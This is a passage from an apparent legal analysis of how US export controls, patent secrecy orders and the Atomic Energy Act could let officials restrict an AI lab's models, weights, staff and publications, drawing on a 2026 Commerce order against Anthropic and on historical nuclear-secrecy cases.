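Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled cyber weapon might itself be technology. That answer would then need an export license, but a recipe or a legal brief would not. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items, so this theory would support a narrower order than his. Under this theory, he could defend a complete ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the company and the government disagreed about.

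Export controls apply much more clearly to a model's weights. The file of weights is itself the technology, because it gives its holder a working copy of the model, and sending it to a server in London is an export by any reading. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule added the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, to the control list. Exporting them required a license, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. The rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download.

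On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. The Harvard essay says that Commerce rescinded it, while Mayer Brown describes only a policy of non-enforcement. The difference could matter to a lab because an agency can quickly resume enforcing a rule that is still on the books. Even if enforced, the rule would have controlled copies of a model's weights but would not have stopped foreigners from using the model over the internet.

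A court would therefore probably uphold an order that barred a lab from sending its weights abroad or showing its code to foreign staff. An order cutting off ordinary customers is doubtful under the law as of June 2026. Either order can take effect within an hour, but litigation over it would take months.

### From an export rule to a public shutdown

The June letter did not prohibit Americans from using Fable 5. They lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from other users in 90 minutes. The government's power to halt a domestic release therefore depended on the lack of an identity check. A lab that expected such an order could build one by asking individual customers for a passport or green card, much as banks check identity before opening an account.

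Business customers would be harder to screen. An American hospital might employ nurses and programmers on temporary visas, and under a letter like Lutnick's it would have to keep them from using the model. Many companies would rather buy from another lab than divide their staff by nationality. The lab would also lose all its foreign revenue. But it could still serve its American customers, and Commerce would need some other law to stop that.

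### A lab that must exclude its foreign researchers

Training a model is less like an export than releasing one. A lab that trains a model in Virginia has sent nothing abroad, so Commerce can interfere only through the people who work on the model.

Suppose the example lab has 100 researchers, 40 of them foreign nationals on temporary visas, and Commerce sends it a letter covering the weights and training code of its unreleased model. The lab must immediately revoke those 40 people's access or obtain licenses for them. It must check each researcher's immigration status carefully, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons under the regulations, and excluding them because they were born abroad could break employment discrimination law.

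The other 60 researchers can go on training models. How much the lab slows down depends on how much of the work its researchers still do. If the model does three quarters of the research and the staff do the rest, losing 40 percent of the staff reduces total output by only a tenth, compared with 40 percent at a company where people do all the work. This estimate is crude, and the lab would lose more if the excluded researchers included the only person who understands some vital part of the system, or if the remaining staff could not check the model's work. But it suggests that such an order becomes less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

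The order could also defeat its own purpose. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model, and might make it much harder for American labs to hire from abroad in the long run. Researchers who lose access might leave for a rival, possibly in another country, and take what they remember about the lab's methods with them.

### A lab that keeps everything at home

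If the lab employs only citizens and permanent residents, keeps its weights and code on American servers, and gives nobody else access, it makes no exports, re-exports or foreign transfers and releases nothing to foreign persons. It therefore does nothing that requires an export license. Foreign shareholders do not change this if they see only financial reports. Some of the cloud provider's technicians might be foreign, but being able to reach the files is not a release if they never open them.

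One part of the act lets the President control the activities of Americans anywhere, even without an export, if they relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or foreign military and intelligence services. Officials might argue that this power covers training a model capable of designing a biological weapon, but the statute refers to "specific" weapons and programs, and a general-purpose model does not fit that wording well. A court would be more receptive if the lab were advising a foreign army.

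The example lab could become such a company, perhaps within weeks, by moving its foreign staff to other work. It could then train its next model without Commerce's permission and let that model design the one after it. Commerce could stop the lab from renting foreign data centers for this work, since that would mean exporting the weights. This restriction might matter to a lab that had run out of computing power at home.

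Export law is better suited to protecting a lead than to preventing one. If officials mainly wanted to keep the lab's methods from China, a letter would cover its weights, source code and unpublished technical documents, including those that foreign employees could see. But the regulations do not control technology that is available to the public without restriction, so researchers could normally remove a method from these controls by publishing a paper about it. Commerce also could not use a letter to stop the lab from sharing its methods with an American competitor.

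The act does not let officials demand a copy of the weights or any work from the lab, but they can bargain for both. After the June episode, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable new models, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. The company says some of this continued earlier cooperation, but it made the promises while the government controlled whether its main product could return to the market.

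### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out government control over releases. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful models before release. It works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models."
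2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that group.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The two sides work together to choose those partners.

The order adds that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Commerce took its authority from the 2018 act rather than from that section, and the order elsewhere preserves every agency's legal powers. The June 12 letter was therefore consistent with the order's text, though few people who read the no-licensing clause on June 2 would have expected it.

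On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned a broad release but limited it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want government approval of access to become the long-term default, but considered a limited start the best way to reach wider availability. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

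### Licensing or cooperation

Critics of different political leanings say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation had expected the executive order to lead to involuntary preapproval and, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), saw the June events as confirmation.

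The strongest evidence for this view is Kessler's testimony. A congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that labs outside the order's framework now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models. That warning makes it hard for labs to decline, even though participation is voluntary.

The government can fairly reply that nobody ordered OpenAI to do anything, and that a company may sensibly accept a short delay while officials check whether a model can attack power grids. On its account, officials sent the Anthropic letter because of one reported flaw, and the letter stopped applying 18 days later, when the company had dealt with the flaw. Kessler said the bureau acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Labs had also been giving government testers early access to models for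 nearly two years, so part of the framework continues existing practice.

Just Security argues that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in a statute. But a lab that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use the freedom this gives them to favor a company in which the President's family had invested, or to give one party's campaign a new model ahead of the other's. It does not report that either has happened.

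Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the system is because the framework is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, and Conner notes that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. With clear tests and deadlines, the system might resemble the voluntary safety checks that other industries accept, but it is effectively a licensing requirement if officials can extend the 30 days whenever they like.

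"De facto licensing" seems a fair description for labs that sell their models worldwide, because Commerce has shown that it can take such a product off the market in an evening. The term fits the example lab less well because that lab's best model has no customers. Its managers could therefore decline to join the framework, and in response Commerce could take away at most the lab's weaker products and its foreign researchers.

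## The Invention Secrecy Act

A lab can normally take a method out of export controls by publishing it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication, even to American readers and even if the inventor never took government money. But the act works only through the patent system, and the example lab has filed no patent application on its key methods.

Congress tied secrecy to patents because an inventor who wants a patent has to disclose the invention. The application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, for wartime only. The 1951 act extended them to peacetime.

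### From application to secrecy order

The procedure is in sections 181 to 188 of Title 35, beginning with the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*:

1. Screening. Patent Office staff check each new application against a list of sensitive technologies supplied by defense agencies.
2. Review. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that disclosing a private invention might harm national security, defense agencies may inspect the application. The President can add agencies to this group, so one with AI expertise could join.
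3. Order. If an agency head concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security," the Commissioner must order the invention kept secret. The Patent Office has no power to refuse.
4. Withholding. Examiners can still decide whether the invention deserves a patent, but the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.
5. Renewal. An order lasts one year, and the Commissioner renews it each time the agency says that the national interest still requires it.

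The list of sensitive technologies is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes AI training methods. The most recent public version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable rafts, according to Nestor.

Secrecy orders also differ in severity. According to the USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the mildest type mainly prevents unlawful exports, another treats the application as classified material, and a general order covers everything else.

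A secrecy order in force during a war continues until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a national emergency declared by the President continues until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's declaration of an emergency in December 1950 kept secrecy orders in force without yearly review until March 1979. Dozens of emergencies are in force today, but the Patent Office still describes orders as lasting one year, presumably because none of those declarations cites section 181. A President who declared an AI emergency could cite that section in the declaration.

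### Penalties, foreign filing and compensation

Anyone who willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, though a general sentencing law can raise the fine. The Patent Office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim against the government over it. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone for disclosure, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

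A lab cannot avoid review by filing abroad first. For an invention made in the United States, it needs a license to file in another country unless six months have passed since its US filing. The lab can lose its US patent for filing without a license, and doing so willfully carries the same criminal penalties as disclosure.

An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order, and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Between 1958 and 1980, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department. The Patent Office lifted all three orders before the Secretary ruled.

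The inventor can claim compensation only after the Patent Office says it would grant a patent if not for the secrecy order. The claim goes to the agency that requested the order and can cover damage caused by the order and any government use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

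The act's requirement that an invention be patentable to qualify for compensation could hurt an AI lab. Courts do not allow patents on abstract mathematical ideas, and many training methods are similar to such ideas. Officials can impose a secrecy order whether or not an invention is patentable, so they could bar a lab from disclosing a method that never qualifies for compensation under the act. The lab would then have to argue that the order took its trade secret, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property.

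Even inventors who qualify have rarely collected much. The House committee counted 29 claims made to the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders, and called the right to compensation "more illusory than real." General Electric received $400,000 in 1977 for past use of a radar invention, plus $875,000 for a license, but part of that was for patent infringement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* reports that two inventors settled with the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015.

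The example lab would also have trouble proving its loss, because it could not show the secret method to potential buyers to find out what they would pay.

### How often the government uses the act

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, from the Federation of American Scientists, has the latest full set of official figures, through fiscal year 2024. The last column counts what officials call "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventors working without government sponsorship.

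| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the National Security Agency requested two. *Your patent sucks*, by patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), reports 6,543 orders in force and 18 new "John Doe" orders for fiscal 2025. An anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, lists 102 new orders and 30 removals that year, a net increase of 72 that matches the change in the total.

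These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 600,000 applications the Patent Office receives each year. Most orders also go to people who expect them. In 1979, for example, 200 of the 243 inventions that received orders already had classification markings when the applications arrived.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

The National Security Agency requested two of the best-known secrecy orders on inventors outside the defense sector, both issued in April 1978. One order, which gave no reason, covered a cipher device for keeping intruders out of computers. Its inventor, George Davida, was a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee with a grant from the National Science Foundation, and the university's research foundation had applied for the patent.

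Davida could hardly have obeyed the secrecy order. He was supposed to report everyone who had received his work, but his department may have sent copies of the technical report to anyone who asked. Several students waiting to see him also overheard the phone call in which he first heard about the order.

Newspapers across the country picked up the story, the university's chancellor asked the National Science Foundation for help, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The National Security Agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. Middle managers had made the decision, and a new, higher-level committee at the agency found the order unwarranted.

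The other order covered a voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Inman had approved this order himself. His reviewers disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman later complained that the dispute had advertised the scrambler.

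In both cases, the evidence of danger was weak, and the inventors won after the disputes became public, without going to court. An agency with better evidence that an AI method is dangerous might resist longer.

Inman also said that if Davida had published in academic journals instead of seeking a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." He told the journal *Science* that the government had no power to classify private research except under the patent and export laws. He wanted rules closer to those for Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret by law no matter who produces it.

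### A lab that has filed nothing

The example lab is in the position Inman described. It has filed no application, so an order would have nothing to cover, and the act does not let officials force an inventor to file. The lab also has a good business reason not to file. The Patent Office normally publishes applications after 18 months, and a lab would struggle to prove that a rival was using its training method inside a private data center.

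Under the usual terms of a government research contract, a company must report inventions it makes in the funded work, and the government can take ownership of an invention if the company doesn't report it or doesn't want the patent. An agency could then file its own patent application and request a secrecy order. A contract to buy access to a finished model would not normally give the government these rights.

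Officials might also find that a competitor has applied for a patent on the same method. The criminal penalty applies to anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order, not just the applicant, so officials could notify the example lab of the order on the competitor's invention and warn it not to publish. But a judge might well refuse to punish the lab for describing something it had worked out independently, and the lab would learn from the warning that its competitor had the method.

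### A lab that has filed for one method

If a lab applies for a patent on one of the ten methods behind its best model and receives a general secrecy order, the order does not cover the other nine, except for details that would reveal the method in the application. The lab keeps its weights and can keep using the method to train new models, because private use does not disclose it.

The order would still inconvenience the lab. People who already knew about the invention could keep working on it, but the lab would need a permit to explain it to new employees or investors. In 1956 the inventor David Pelton Moore received an order on a rubber-based explosive while seeking money from the United Mine Workers, and he testified that the order ended the union's interest. The restriction would affect the example lab less than most companies, because the lab can give the work to its model without telling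 another person.

The order probably wouldn't stop the lab from selling access to the model either. In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer explained the difference between supplying a product and disclosing how to make it. He said he could give anyone a barrel of ship paint and defy them to analyze and copy it within a reasonable time, but a patent application for the paint would be "a book which tells the complete story." A customer who asks a model questions is more like the person with the barrel. But if the answers let rivals reconstruct the training method, officials could argue that releasing the model disclosed the invention.

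The lab might also challenge the order under the First Amendment. Courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid speech in advance, so Nestor argues that orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional. The government could reply that the lab chose to seek a patent and accepted the conditions. But the Patent Office treats an order as binding even after the inventor abandons the application, which weakens that reply. No court had ruled on the question by 1980, and Nestor finds that challenges remain rare, partly because an inventor may lose the chance to sue once the order is lifted.

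A lab that wanted to make its method public could publish it before applying for a patent. US law generally gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply. Nestor argues that changes in 2013 widened this exception and made secrecy orders less effective.

### What officials would learn from the application

A good patent application would teach the government's engineers how to carry out the method, but only as it stood on the filing date. It would not include the model weights, and it would probably leave out most of the code, the training data and the record of failed experiments.

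Officials may not be free to use even what a patent application discloses. Under the Patent Office's rules in 1980, agency reviewers had to sign a statement that they would use what they read only to administer the secrecy law. Yet Congress provided compensation for government use "resulting from" the inventor's disclosure, so it evidently expected some use. An agency that copied a lab's method from an application would probably owe the lab money, at least if the method was patentable.

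### Using a patent and paying later

A separate law, section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code (*Patent and copyright cases*), lets the government use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction to stop the use. The same rule protects contractors who act for the government with its authorization or consent. *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?* (Morten and Duan, 2020) recommends using this power in pandemics and other national crises.

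If the example lab held a patent on an efficient way to train models, the Pentagon could help a rival catch up by authorizing it to use that method in a military project. The lab could claim payment but could not stop the work.

Section 1498 covers only an invention "described in and covered by a patent," and anyone can read a patent. It removes a legal obstacle for people who already know how to do something, but it gives them no new knowledge and gives officials no power to demand a trade secret.

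The section has a similar rule for copyright. If officials already had a copy of the lab's code, copyright law would let the lab claim money but not stop them from running it. Officials would still need some other law to get the copy.

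## The Atomic Energy Act and secrecy for privately developed knowledge

For nuclear technology, the Atomic Energy Act is much broader than the Invention Secrecy Act, which does not cover a method that nobody has tried to patent. It makes information about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, and the government has applied that rule to companies that did the research with their own money. AI has no equivalent law, so these rules do not cover the example lab's training methods. Officials who wanted such a law would probably start from the Atomic Energy Act, and its history with private companies is a fair guide to how an AI version would work.

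### What Congress did in 1946 and 1954

During World War II the US government kept even the existence of its atomic bomb project secret. After the war, Congress had to decide how much scientists could disclose. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and let the government restrict only the techniques for applying it. Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, McMahon's committee then dropped the distinction between basic science and its applications and created a single category of secret information, Restricted Data.

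The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy. It made the government the owner of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), ended private patents on atomic weapons, and created the Atomic Energy Commission to run the field. The senators behind the act did not expect secrecy to work for long. Their report said that other nations could and would discover the same things, and that the protection secrecy offered "grows weaker day by day."

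By 1953 companies wanted to build nuclear power plants, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the act to let them. They could own and run reactors under a license from the Commission, but the government still owned the fuel until Congress changed the rule in 1964. They could also see Restricted Data in certain fields if they followed the Commission's security rules.

Congress barely changed the definition of Restricted Data in the 1954 act. It covers "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies it or moves it into another class of secrets. Under the 1954 act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

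The 1954 act also covered inventors who preferred not to file for a patent. Anyone who invented something useful in atomic energy had 90 days to report it to the Commission or apply for a patent. If an invention was important enough, the Commission could use it and license it to other companies, which paid the owner a royalty. Under a similar rule for AI, the example lab would have to disclose its key methods to the government within months, and officials could then pass them to its rivals.

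### Recapturing material and running licensed plants

Section 108 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies when Congress declares a war or a national emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, can then suspend licenses, order "the recapture of any special nuclear material," order a licensed plant to operate, and send people in to carry out those orders. The government must pay for damage caused by recapturing material or operating a plant. The section is still in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* repeats it for companies that hold nuclear material.

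An AI version of section 108 would cover three of the four demands. Officials could stop a lab by suspending its license, take its weights as they would take uranium, and run its data centers for the government. None of the plant-seizure laws gives officials all three powers.

But section 108 is narrow. It takes effect only if Congress declares an emergency, so a President's declaration is not enough. It also applies only to companies that hold a license and accepted these conditions when they entered the business, and training an AI model requires no license. Today the section could reach the example lab only through its electricity supply. If a nuclear plant powered the lab's data center, officials could suspend the plant's license, and the cloud provider would have to buy electricity elsewhere.

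### Why ordinary classification does not reach a lab

Officials classify most government secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, rather than as Restricted Data. The order lets them classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, points out that an earlier order had the same test.

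A lab's private training methods do not meet that test, even if they are dangerous. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the results of private research until the government acquired "a proprietary interest" in them, unless the research used or revealed classified information that the researcher had received.

If the Pentagon pays a lab to adapt a model for classified networks, officials can classify the adapted model because it is work produced for the government. They can also classify research that builds on secrets they gave the lab. But a contract for one model would not normally cover the research the lab does for itself. If officials obtained a copy of the weights, they could classify that copy, but they would have trouble arguing that the lab's original had become government information.

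The President could rewrite the executive order on classification to include private AI research, but that would probably achieve little against a lab that refused to cooperate, because classification rules bind only government employees and people who have signed secrecy agreements. The President would need a statute to impose them on anyone else, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in the steel case. Patent secrecy and export controls would normally leave the example lab free to publish its methods, so only a new law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data provisions would fully cover them.

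### Whether the nuclear law covers private research

The government has always maintained that "all data" includes private data. In 1947, however, the Attorney General wrote only that Congress had probably meant to cover private work. He suggested an amendment to remove the doubt, perhaps with the words "whatever the source or origin," but Congress never passed one.

In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted a regulation for what they later called Private Restricted Data. The next year Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, objected that controlling private research was a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to say so if it had intended it. The New York City Bar Association called the Commission's reading of the Act "fragile support" for such a limit on people's rights, and also thought the regulation was unconstitutional. The Commission revised the draft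 several times and abandoned it in 1969.

In a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, law professor Mary Cheh found evidence in the Atomic Energy Act both for and against applying it to privately developed information. The act's definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for private work, and its patent sections assume that private applications may contain such data. But other sections regulate who may have "access" to the data, which makes sense only if the government already holds it. Congress also wrote in 1954 that the Atomic Energy Commission could restrict information only as far as a law allowed. Cheh concluded that courts should not read the act to cover private research unless Congress clearly said so, because that reading would raise serious constitutional problems.

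The Energy Department, which took over the Commission's classification work, still claims the power to classify privately generated information. Its rule, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*, allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to do so, in writing, and requires the department to then publish a notice. The department introduced these safeguards in 1998 after public interest groups criticized the classification of private information altogether. The safeguards are hard to reconcile with the theory that nuclear information is secret from birth, since in practice an inventor learns that an idea is secret when an official finds out about it and decides to classify it.

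### Gas centrifuges: permission, then a shutdown

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop one. The Atomic Energy Commission worried that centrifuges would let other countries make bomb material cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and keeping American companies out would have left the market to the Europeans.

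In April 1961, the Commission responded by requiring companies working on centrifuges to get the permit normally needed to see the government's nuclear secrets. The requirement applied even if a company wanted no government information, so it was in effect asking for access to its own research. The staff's proposed terms also gave the Commission the company's technical data and a license to use its inventions in return for royalties.

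By 1964 the government's own contractors were well ahead of the private companies, and the Commission no longer saw much reason to share its data. The staff considered banning private work on centrifuges outright but rejected the idea because they feared it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without paying for it. Cheh writes that four companies could continue as government contractors under a "no-funds contract," which placed obligations on them without paying them.

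In March 1967 the Commission decided that privately sponsored centrifuge work should end. The companies may have kept legal ownership of their inventions, but they could no longer use what they had learned. This was catastrophic for one company, which had no other business. Cheh found no evidence that any of them challenged the decision in court. A Commission lawyer had concluded in 1965 that the government would owe no compensation for such restrictions, and no judge ever tested that opinion.

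The Commission could end private research without losing the most advanced work because its own program was better. Officials facing a lab with a real takeoff lead would not have a better program. If they shut down the lab's research, the country would lose the most advanced work in the field unless they had first obtained the model weights and enough of the staff to continue it.

### KMS Fusion: a bargain with the regulator

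KMS Industries was a small technology company run by Keeve Siegel, a physicist turned entrepreneur. One of its consultants, the physicist Keith Brueckner, thought lasers could compress tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel until the fuel fused and released energy, and he hoped to build small power plants this way. But a hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fuel until it fuses, and Brueckner had learned about the bomb as a government consultant in the 1950s.

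When Brueckner told the government about his results in October 1969, officials ordered the company to stop work immediately, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015). Neither Brueckner nor Siegel knew that a government laboratory at Livermore, California, had been studying laser fusion in secret since 1960. Some officials suspected Brueckner of selling ideas he had picked up in government work and threatened him with jail.

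Siegel and Brueckner appealed to the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who let KMS proceed in early 1970 on condition that it keep the work secret. With no regulation to rely on, the Commission went back to no-cost contracts, under which KMS paid for its own research and accepted the government's classification rules.

The company also kept its patents, though they took years to be granted. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein 2008), the physicist recalls applying for a patent on his fuel pellets in July 1970 and receiving it in October 1981. He remembers the Commission as strict but fair, and thinks it delayed the company by only a few months. Alex Wellerstein, the historian who interviewed him, notes that the letters from the time give a different impression.

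Government disclosure probably hurt KMS more than government secrecy did. In 1972, after Siegel told reporters that officials were trying to silence the company, the government let the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls describe laser fusion in public. His article in *Nature* that September made the basic idea public, and the company lost most of its head start. Brueckner resented this because he had not been free to publish the same points.

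KMS still produced the first laser fusion neutrons in the United States on May 1, 1974, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. But its calculations had been far too optimistic, and it could not afford the lasers it needed. Siegel died in 1975 after having a stroke while asking a congressional committee for support. By 1976 the company was doing contract research for the government, according to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978).

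A law like this for AI would give officials the same control over timing. They could stop one lab from publishing a discovery, then let a rival publish it a year later. That risk would be greatest if the government ran its own AI lab or depended heavily on one company's models.

### SILEX: secrecy the owners accepted

The Australian company Silex Systems began developing a laser process for enriching uranium in 1992. In 1996, the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to develop the process further. In June 2001, the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of it as Restricted Data, according to the department's public notice, which does not specify them.

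After the decision, the companies kept their rights in the process and could continue developing it in secret. Silex later licensed it to General Electric. An Energy Department official described the procedure to Secrecy News as "non-adversarial," and the owners did not contest it. They had little reason to, since secrecy also kept the details from their competitors, and nobody can build an enrichment plant in the United States without the government's permission.

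As of May 2021, this was the most recent time the government had classified privately generated nuclear information, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). The government has rarely used the power, but the number of formal decisions understates its effect. Energy Department officials told Secrecy News that they had classified at least one other private laser process, and that the department had long approached companies whose work might need review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to notify it and ask what was secret.

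An AI lab would probably find the SILEX arrangement easiest to accept. Frontier labs already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so an order to continue would burden them little at first. The burden would grow when they wanted to hire foreign researchers, answer investors' questions or sell abroad.

### United States v. Progressive

The government has gone to court against a private party over Restricted Data in only a few cases, all of them about publishing. In 1950, *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. At the Commission's request, the editors cut parts of the article and destroyed the copies already printed, so the government did not need to sue.

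In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents, and the government did not claim that anyone had stolen any. One draft reached a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sent it to the Energy Department. The department said that about 20 percent of the text was Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

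Judge Robert Warren heard both sides and temporarily barred publication on March 9 (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). On March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction.

1. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to communicate Restricted Data if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also allows the government to ask for an injunction.
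2. The article contained ideas vital to the bomb that Warren could not find in public sources. Some of the facts were public, but Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and put them together.
3. The First Amendment almost always prevents judges from blocking publication in advance, but Warren thought this article fell within the narrow exception for grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
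4. A mistake in either direction would be serious, but not equally so. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing the article "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," as quoted by Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

The Atomic Energy Act made a large difference because it allowed Warren to issue an order blocking publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, partly because Congress had passed no law allowing such an order.

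The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. He heard them in a closed session on June 12 but left it in place. They also appealed, but before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of the same material. Because that material was now public, the government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November 1979 issue.

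As a result, no higher court has decided whether the injunction was constitutional. In a settlement in September 1980, the government promised not to prosecute anyone, and Warren released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The defendants still had to pay legal costs of roughly $250,000. An Energy Department official told Congress that the act had worked, because judges had enforced it even though the information got out. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself, a department lawyer answered, "That may very well be true."

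Cheh thought that the act, if it covered private information, almost certainly violated the First Amendment. The phrase "all data" covers much harmless speech. The requirement that the speaker have "reason to believe" the speech would cause harm is also weak, because officials can satisfy it by telling the speaker that they believe it would. But most judges would hesitate to allow publication of a working bomb design. A court might well uphold a narrow order about a truly dangerous fact without accepting the act's whole category of restricted data.

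If the government tried to stop the example lab from publishing a paper on its training methods today, its position would be closer to the one it had in the Pentagon Papers case than in the case before Warren. No statute covers AI methods, so a judge would have to rely on the government's evidence of immediate harm, or on an export rule whose treatment of published research favors the lab.

If an AI lab's model worked out a correct design for a nuclear weapon, the design would already fall within the Atomic Energy Act's words "all data," even if the model had assembled it entirely from public physics. Warren accepted that assembling public facts can produce a secret. Officials could use that reasoning to seek an injunction against releasing a model that gives such answers. The lab could respond by filtering out those answers, as it does for other dangerous requests. The injunction would also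 let the lab keep training and would not give the government a copy of the weights.

### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

A physical constraint reinforced nuclear secrecy. A country that learned how to build a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and in the United States the government owned all of it. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but private companies own most of it and rent it to the public. Someone who steals a finished model also needs far less computing power to run it than the lab used to train it.

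Congress also had a different starting point in 1946, when almost everything about atomic weapons was already secret because the government had produced it. Congress only had to preserve that secrecy. AI researchers, by contrast, have published their methods for decades and often move between companies. A secrecy law passed now could cover a lab's newest advances, but not the large body of knowledge those advances build on.

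Congress would also struggle to define which AI knowledge is secret. Nuclear physics offers some natural boundaries. In 1948 the Commission opened all research in the physical and biological sciences except work on weapons, on fission, or on elements heavier than number 90, thorium. But the techniques that train an AI model to write malicious code are largely the same ones that train it to write a spreadsheet. A ban on disclosing "all data" about training models would cover university courses. A threshold based on computing power would be narrower, but it could miss new methods, which researchers often discover in small experiments long before anyone uses them in a large training run.

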